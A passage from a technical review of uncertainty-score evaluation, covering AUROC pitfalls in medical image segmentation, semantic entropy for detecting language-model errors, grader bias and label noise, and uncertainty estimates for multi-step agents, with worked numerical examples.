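| IDH mutation | Both | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 2.03 | 0.09 |
| Co-deletion | Dropout | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 3.55 | 0.03 |
| Co-deletion | Ensemble | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 3.90 | 0.03 |
| Co-deletion | Both | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 2.84 | 0.03 |
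| Grade | Dropout | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| Grade | Ensemble | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.04 | 0.13 |
| Grade | Both | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Outline | Dropout | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 4.95 | 0.13 |
| Outline | Ensemble | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.91 | 0.12 |
| Outline | Both | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 6.37 | 0.12 |

The best method depends on the measure. For tumour grade, the plain ensemble has the best AUROC, AUPRC and lift but the worst AURC, probably because it makes slightly more mistakes. For IDH mutations, dropout has the highest lift, while the combined method has the lowest AURC.

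For outlines, dropout has the highest AUPRC but the combined method has the highest lift, mostly because lift cannot exceed one divided by the error rate. That limit is about 6.0 for dropout and about 8 for the combined method, so even a perfect ranking of dropout's errors would have a lower lift than the combined method's 6.37. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect AUPRC, the two are nearly equal, at 78% for dropout and 76% for the combined method.

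The AURC also defines error differently for outlines. The AUROC and AUPRC depend on the 0.70 cut-off, whereas the AURC averages one minus the Dice score. Outlines that count as correct still overlap imperfectly with the truth, so the AURC can stay at 0.12 or 0.13 even when the AUROC is about 0.95.

Mosquera Rojas and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for all these measures, and most differences between methods are small compared with the widths of those intervals. For IDH mutations, dropout made about 38 errors, and the interval for its AUROC runs from 0.62 to 0.82. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives almost the same interval, 0.63 to 0.83. The researchers sensibly conclude that no method is consistently best. Since all three methods classified the same patients, they could have tested the differences more directly by drawing the same patients for every method in each bootstrap round and recording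 the differences between the methods' scores.

The AUROC of 0.84 for co-deletion is less impressive than it looks. Only 25 of the 230 tumours with a known status had the co-deletion, so a network that always predicted "no" would be 89% accurate, and this one was 90% accurate. The published figures for dropout fit only one set of counts, in which the network missed 22 of the 25 co-deletions and wrongly predicted a co-deletion in two other tumours.

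Almost all the network's errors are thus missed co-deletions, and almost all its correct answers are for tumours without one, so detecting its errors is nearly the same task as detecting co-deletions. The network's AUROC for that task was 0.85. A doctor could find most of the errors by checking the tumours with the highest predicted probability of co-deletion, without a separate uncertainty score.

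### Choosing which voxels to count

When a network outlines a tumour, it classifies every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Most voxels are far from any tumour and easy to classify. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that uncertainty correlated strongly with the quality of the outline when averaged over the predicted tumour, but hardly at all when averaged over the whole brain. They think the many easy background voxels dilute the signal.

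Easy voxels, by contrast, raise a voxel-level AUROC. For this reason, Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026) left most of them out in *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*. PET/CT scans combine a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer with an X-ray image of its anatomy. The researchers trained five networks to mark cancerous lesions in such scans. Their uncertainty score was the epistemic part of the entropy, which reflects disagreement between the networks.

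For each validation scan, the calculation included only voxels inside a true or predicted lesion, which are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. It excluded the true negatives, which are correctly labelled background voxels.

An invented scan shows what including the background would do. Suppose the network correctly marks 1,000 lesion voxels and correctly labels 10 million background voxels. A random wrong voxel is more uncertain than a random correct lesion voxel 60% of the time, and more uncertain than a random background voxel 99% of the time. The AUROC over everything is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of correct voxels of each kind:

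(1,000 × 0.60 + 10,000,000 × 0.99) / 10,001,000 = 0.99.

If the 60% dropped to 50%, uncertainty would be useless within lesions, but the AUROC would still be 0.99. With the background excluded, the AUROC would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

Biswas and colleagues found that uncertainty detected false positives significantly better than false negatives, though they show the AUROCs only as plots. The false-positive result is directly useful to a radiologist, who can see which voxels the network marked and wants to know which of those marks are wrong. The test compares the wrong marks with the correct ones.

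To find missed lesions, a radiologist has to search the unmarked part of the scan, so the uncertainty score should distinguish missed voxels from correctly labelled background. The study's false-negative result instead compares missed voxels with correctly marked lesion voxels, some of which are themselves uncertain because they lie at a lesion's edge. A low AUROC here doesn't mean that the score fails to make missed lesions stand out from the background.

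Two other results suggest that the score does contain information about missed lesions. In a typical scan, missed voxels had higher uncertainty than correctly labelled background. The researchers also trained new networks with the uncertainty map as an extra input. On unseen scans from the same collection, the average volume of missed lesions fell by about a third, but the volume wrongly marked as cancer more than doubled. Some of the improvement may therefore come from marking more of the body as cancer.

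Including all the background would make the comparison too easy again. A compromise would be to compare missed lesions with background that also shows high tracer uptake, such as some healthy organs, because a radiologist could confuse those with cancer.

### Thousands of voxels from a few lesions

A scan with thousands of wrong voxels can still contain too few independent errors, because neighbouring voxels show nearly the same tissue and the network classifies them using much of the same surrounding image. If it misses one voxel in the middle of a lesion, it probably misses the voxels around it too, with similar uncertainty.

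Biswas and colleagues resampled their scans to voxels of about 12.5 cubic millimetres, so a lesion 2.7 cm across contains about 800 voxels. If a network misses ten such lesions, it gets about 8,000 voxels wrong but has made only ten separate mistakes.

Statisticians use a simple approximation for the amount of independent evidence in grouped data:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of observations, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 8,000 voxels are worth about 20 independent errors. Suppose the AUROC is 0.75, there are five times as many correct voxels as wrong ones, and the correct voxels are equally correlated. Treating all the voxels as independent gives a standard error of 0.003, but the true figure is closer to 0.07.

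The usual bootstrap has the same problem if it draws individual voxels, because almost every new set will contain voxels from all ten lesions. Drawing whole patients avoids this, because a patient with an unusual missed lesion then appears several times in some sets and not at all in others, and the AUROC varies as a result.

Biswas and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by calculating a separate AUROC for each scan and comparing the results across scans. This also prevents the patients with the most disease from dominating the results, since one scan in the collection has 1,031 lesions. But they used tests designed for two unrelated groups to compare the AUROCs for false positives with those for false negatives. Most of these AUROCs come in pairs from the same scan, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

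Scans and photographs can be related too. One of Biswas and colleagues' test collections contains 200 scans of only 100 patients, each scanned with two different tracers. A bootstrap should resample patients and keep each patient's two scans together. Many of the deepfake images also show the same politicians or come from the same text prompts, and Gardoș acknowledges not adjusting for this. If several of the 21 errors are versions of the same scene, the AUROC of 1.00 rests on even less evidence than it seems to.

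## Answers from language models: detecting wrong answers when correctness must itself be judged

Researchers label a classifier's prediction right or wrong by comparing the predicted class with the true one. Language models answer in free text, where many wordings can be equally right. Asked who wrote *Frankenstein*, a model might answer "Mary Shelley", "The author of Frankenstein is Mary Shelley" or "Shelley, in 1818".

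A correct answer can be worded in many ways. This makes uncertainty harder to measure, because a model can be sure of an answer but unsure how to phrase it. It also makes the correctness labels less reliable, because a person, a text-overlap rule or another language model has to grade each answer, and all of them make mistakes. An uncertainty score can then get a high AUROC partly by predicting the grader's mistakes instead of the model's.

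### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring entropy over meanings instead of sentences. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. They used ten for most experiments.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
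3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

In the second step, another language model checks whether two answers entail each other, given the question. "Mary Shelley" and "The author of Frankenstein is Mary Shelley" pass this check as answers to the question above, although a name on its own entails nothing. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

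Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and never uses the same wording twice:

| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 3.32 bits | 1.30 bits |

The semantic entropy for the second question is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the model looks equally uncertain about both questions.

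This example uses the discrete version of the method, which only counts the answers in each group, so it works with models whose probabilities aren't available. The standard version weights each answer by its probability. It first averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), because otherwise a long answer would have a very low probability just for being long. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

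Ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still repeat its main answer in all ten samples 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. The discrete version also produces many ties, since there are only 42 ways to divide ten answers into groups by size.

The result also depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer got a high uncertainty score. Studies also use different models to check entailment. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses a different model from some earlier versions of the method, which could change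 the groups.

### The results from 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school mathematics). They left out the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models would have made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

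The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Uncertainty score | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to its own answer being true, after seeing up to 20 graded examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of wordings | 0.691 |
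| Embedding regression | Classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The gap of about 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy is the clearest evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps. Unlike P(True) and embedding regression, semantic entropy also needs no graded examples. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. However, P(True) improved with model size, so semantic entropy's 2024 lead over it may not hold for much larger models.

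The method targets confabulations, here meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time. How well it works therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes a model makes.

Suppose 80% of right answers have a semantic entropy of zero. A wrong answer that the model always repeats also has zero entropy, so it ties with these and scores below the other 20%. It therefore has a 40% chance of ranking above a random right answer, counting ties as half. If every other wrong answer has a 95% chance, the AUROC is 0.84 when repeated answers make up 20% of the mistakes and 0.62 when they make up 60%.

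Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers split these into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. A claim's uncertainty score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. With so few wrong claims, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 even if the claims were independent, and claims about the same person probably aren't.

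### The area under the rejection-accuracy curve

A language model can refuse to answer the questions it is most uncertain about. To measure the benefit, Farquhar and colleagues used a discard test with accuracy on the vertical axis. They summarized it by the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, where higher is better. This area equals one minus the AURC, apart from small differences in calculation. For the ten predictions in the earlier example, the area is 0.87, compared with an expected 0.70 for a random score.

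Averaged over the five datasets, semantic entropy had both the largest area and the highest AUROC. On the biographies, it gave the most accurate results until 20% of the claims had been removed, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate.

Like AURC, the area depends heavily on how accurate the model is. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports both measures for semantic entropy on Falcon-7B, one of the models from 2024:

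| Dataset | AUROC | Rejection-accuracy area |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.499 |
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.549 |
| NQ | 0.716 | 0.369 |
| SVAMP | 0.698 | 0.279 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.251 |

Semantic entropy ranks the mistakes best on BioASQ, but the area is larger on TriviaQA. The areas for SVAMP and SQuAD are small mainly because Falcon-7B got most of those questions wrong. A perfect uncertainty score has an area of only 0.52 for a model that is right 20% of the time, while a random score has an expected area of 0.90 for a model that is right 90% of the time. The area is therefore unsuitable for comparing ranking quality between datasets.

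### Semantic entropy in later tests

Semantic entropy has performed well on factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that it had an average AUROC of 0.826 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.646 for the probability of the answer's wording. A probe (a small classifier that uses the model's internal state) reached 0.801 without extra sampling. The probe may be the better choice for a service that answers millions of questions, if graded examples are available to train it. Every method did much worse on a set of medical questions.

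Kernel language entropy improves the grouping step by measuring how similar the sampled answers are, so two answers can be partly alike instead of simply the same or different. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with other scores on 12 models that process images and text, and it had the highest AUROC on 11. P(True) came second and caught up with it on the largest models, which fits the trend from 2024.

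Semantic entropy gave much weaker results on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), where its AUROC was only 0.595. A combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. Choosing the best run probably exaggerates the gap, but 0.595 is poor in any case. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Semantic entropy and token probabilities miss different mistakes, so combining them helps, but wrong answers that a model gives consistently and confidently remain hard to detect.

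In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) extended semantic entropy to groups of models, including commercial models from 2026 such as Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra. They sampled ten answers from each of three models, grouped all the answers by meaning, averaged the three models' distributions over these groups and took the entropy of the result. As with an ordinary ensemble, this pooled entropy equals the models' average entropy plus a term that reflects their disagreement.

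Pooled entropy had an AUROC of 0.764 for small open models, 0.906 for larger open models and 0.793 for commercial models. Disagreement alone did better for the commercial models, at 0.819. These figures come from two benchmarks of questions about images, where the system chooses from a fixed set of answers. This made grading easy, but it also means the results are little evidence of how well these measures work on free text.

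The methods' AUROCs are also hard to compare directly, because each method picks its own answer to a question and is therefore scored on a different set of mistakes. Ashukha and colleagues described the same problem for classifiers. Surprisingly, the commercial models were right only 71% of the time on average, against 88% for open models with roughly 30 billion parameters. If the commercial models lost points because of the study's prompts or its way of extracting answers, their AUROC partly measures how well the methods detect formatting failures.

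### A different grader, a different winner

Most of these studies use an automatic grader to label answers as correct or incorrect. Text-overlap rules such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words or phrases that an answer shares with the reference answer. Embedding methods convert both texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. A judge model is a language model that decides whether the answer matches the reference. Methods that produce a similarity score also need a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct.

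In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four question datasets, grading the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with uncertainty scores under text-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under judge models.

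Four people graded each of 450 answers to test which automatic graders could be trusted. Judge models' grades matched the human grades best. Most text-overlap and embedding graders matched them poorly, partly because their results depended heavily on the cut-off and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient grader. They counted how often each score ranked among the top three, first with the average over several judge models and then with whichever grader suited that score best:

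| Uncertainty score | Average of several judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Probability of the model's most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Average probability per token | 13% | 44% |

With a favourable grader, the probability of the least likely token ranks in the top three in half of the tests instead of an eighth, even though the answers and scores are the same. This is a strong reason for researchers to choose the grader before they see the results.

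Some graders can give a perfect answer a score of zero just because it is short. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common software for ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, gives zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words. The usual BLEU software requires at least four words. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two.

### Random grading mistakes

A grader's mistakes may have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, as if someone had flipped labels at random. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of truly wrong answers among those labelled wrong, and b the share of truly right answers among those labelled right. The observed AUROC compares a random answer labelled wrong with a random one labelled right. There are four possibilities:

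| Labelled wrong | Labelled right | Share of pairs | Chance that the first is more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | Truly right | ab | A |
| Truly wrong | Truly wrong | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Truly right | Truly right | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Truly right | Truly wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

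Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the grader flips 10% of the labels. It labels 34 answers as wrong, 27 of them correctly, so a = 27/34 = 0.79. It labels 66 as right, 63 of them correctly, so b = 63/66 = 0.95. The factor a + b − 1 is 0.75, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.72.

The same 10% of flipped labels does more damage when the model is more accurate:

| Share of answers that are truly wrong | Observed AUROC if the true one is 0.80 | Observed AUROC of a perfect score |
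|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In the last row, most of the answers labelled wrong are right, because the grader has so many right answers to mislabel. This makes an excellent uncertainty score look mediocre. As language models improve, graders have to improve too, or the tests will stop detecting good scores.

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, where p is the share of flipped labels. It assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers and gives 0.74 for the example with 30% errors. The general formula follows from the derivation by Santilli and colleagues, who describe the AUROC as noisy but unbiased when the mistakes are random. By their own formula, however, the AUROC moves towards 0.5, although the order of the methods stays the same apart from sampling error.

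The formula can also be solved for the true AUROC, A, if people regrade a random sample of the answers with each label to estimate a and b. With a factor of 0.75, an observed AUROC of 0.72 implies a true one of about 0.8. This correction is valid only if the grading mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score.

### Why short answers can distort the AUROC

Random grading mistakes shrink every AUROC by the same factor, so they can't explain why the ranking of methods changes with the grader. Santilli and colleagues traced these changes to a bias that some uncertainty scores share with some graders.

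ROUGE-L is a text-overlap rule based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. It is usually computed as an F1 score. If the reference and the answer are both "Mary Shelley", F1 is 1. If the answer is instead "The author of Frankenstein is Mary Shelley", recall is still 1, but precision is only 2/7, so F1 falls to 0.44. With the common cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong.

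The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, because it is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the two-word answer has a probability of 0.81 and the seven-word answer 0.48. A score based on this probability therefore marks the long answer as more uncertain. Because the grader incorrectly marks that answer wrong, the test counts the higher uncertainty as a success, even though it gives users a reason to doubt a correct answer.

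To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are correct. The grader labels half of the correct long answers as wrong but makes no other mistakes.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 70 | 70 |
| Truly wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Labelled right | 70 | 35 |
| Labelled wrong | 30 | 65 |

A score that only indicates whether an answer is long has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its observed AUROC with these labels is 0.68. Suppose a useful score has a true AUROC of 0.70 and is unrelated to length. The grader's mistakes are random with respect to this score, with a = 60/95 and b = 1, so its observed AUROC is only 0.63, which is lower than that of the useless length score.

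The bias can also work against a score that tends to be lower for long answers. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could have a similar effect to length, since they may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. If the same language model provides both the uncertainty score and the grades, its weaknesses may affect both. Santilli's team recommends judge models, but only after checking their grades against human grades on the task in question.

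A simple safeguard is to include answer length among the uncertainty scores. If length detects wrong answers well, researchers can compare the scores again among answers of similar length. Such a result shows that the labels need checking, but it doesn't prove that the grader is biased, because a model may give longer answers when it doesn't know something.

### Using several judges

Verdicts on whether an answer is correct can change with the judge model, the prompt or even a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, a margin of about 0.08 in either direction. Using four varied judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten helped little. All the judge calls for their study cost about $40.

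Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the result steadier but doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. If each of three judges flips 10% of labels independently, the expected AUROC in the example with 30% errors is 0.72 for each judge and for their average. Taking the majority label reduces the flips to 2.8% and raises the observed AUROC to 0.78. Real judges probably share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Neither method would remove a preference that all the judges share.

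Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested uncertainty scores on tasks that need no judge: programming problems, where automatic tests check the code, and writing tasks with rules that a program can verify. No score was best on every kind of task, and simple scores were often competitive outside question answering. Grading these tasks automatically avoids a judge's errors, but a score that works for code may not work for medical questions.

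### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get an uncertainty score is to prompt the model for one. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found this to be among the weakest methods. About 10% of the responses contained no readable confidence, and 80.7% of the others gave the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was correct.

Such a score can't rank most of the predictions against one another, because 80.7% of them share the maximum confidence. Suppose 30% of the answers are wrong, and mistakes are twice as common among the other 19.3% as among those with maximum confidence. If those 19.3% count as one group, the AUROC is only 0.59. After removing that group, a discard test would have to discard answers at random. Larger models didn't solve the problem, but the newer and larger ones were better at declining to answer. For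 two of the models, declining to answer beat every uncertainty score on one of the study's measures.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect a style of speaking learned in training, and can change with the wording of the prompt. A prompt that makes a model sound more cautious may therefore not help users find its mistakes.

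Stated confidence does better in some settings. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) tested it in systems that write arguments for and against a claim and weigh them to reach a verdict. Stated confidence came first in 18 comparisons and semantic entropy in 7. The paper suggests that grouping by meaning becomes harder as texts get longer. However, it compared the methods by the accuracy of the verdicts, and a score that is useful for weighing arguments may not be the best at detecting mistakes.

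### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching for documents and then answering from them. Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores for each step don't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 60% of the time when mistakes are independent, and 95% of the time when they always occur together.

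Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had an agent answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where the answer usually requires combining facts from several documents. The agent could take up to six steps, and at each one it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions. The table shows how well different estimates separated successful runs from failed ones over all 954 steps:

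| Estimate of success | AUROC | Available during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps so far | 0.562 | Yes |
| Probability of success stated by the agent | 0.591 | Yes |
| Product of its confidence in each step so far | 0.630 | Yes |
| Progress through the run and its final length | 0.645 | No |

The agent's own estimate was barely better than counting steps, a small difference for a sample with only 103 failed runs. Its Brier score was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The product of the step confidences did better, but it falls with every step that isn't completely certain, so part of its success may come from reflecting the number of steps.

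The last row of the table shows how the length of a run can mislead. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with only 13% for runs that reached the six-step limit, where the agent often never gave an answer. The final length therefore predicts the outcome well, but it is unknown until the run ends. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing every score with a baseline that uses only the steps taken so far.

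They also found that the agent was underconfident in early steps and overconfident in later ones, a shift that was hidden when all the steps were pooled. They estimated margins of error by resampling whole runs instead of single steps. The main experiment used an open model from 2024, and they caution against applying its results to current frontier agents.

### From a rejection curve to a working policy

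Yu and colleagues tested their pooled entropy on a multi-agent system. A language model answered 100 science questions about images it had no access to. It queried three small vision models for evidence over three rounds before answering, and 63 of its answers were correct. The uncertainty score for each question was the highest pooled entropy in any round.

The pooled entropy had an AUROC of 0.619 for detecting the 37 wrong answers and a rejection-accuracy area of 0.699. A random score would get an area of about 0.63 and a perfect one about 0.92, so the pooled entropy is roughly a quarter of the way from random to perfect. All the scores in this experiment were tested on the same 37 mistakes, which makes the comparison fairer than the earlier one. But the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.50 to 0.74, so the result is weak evidence that the pooled entropy even beats chance.

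The researchers warn that the area under the curve is an offline measure and "does not by itself demonstrate an online abstention policy". They drew the curve by sorting 100 finished runs, but a system in use, such as the one in the clinic that refers eye scans, needs a threshold fixed in advance.

With agents, the highest entropy over three rounds is only known after the third, when the system has already done most of the work. An earlier decision would have to use the scores available by then. If the system responded to high uncertainty by asking for more evidence, the rest of the run would change, and we couldn't tell from the recorded runs how it would have ended.

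Pooled entropy also became less informative in later rounds. When the researchers had the system give a trial answer after each round, the AUROC of that round's pooled entropy fell from 0.634 to 0.598 and then 0.551. They suggest that the later rounds cleared up what was unclear in the images, leaving mistakes in reasoning that don't show up in the vision models' answers.

A policy that uses the score to stop runs also changes the data for later tests, because the stopped runs have no final outcome. Lin and colleagues advise switching the policy off during evaluation or correcting for the missing runs. To test the policy itself, researchers could fix the threshold on one set of tasks and randomly assign new tasks to run with or without the policy. They could count the wrong answers it prevents, the tasks it abandons that would have succeeded, and the extra work it creates for people.
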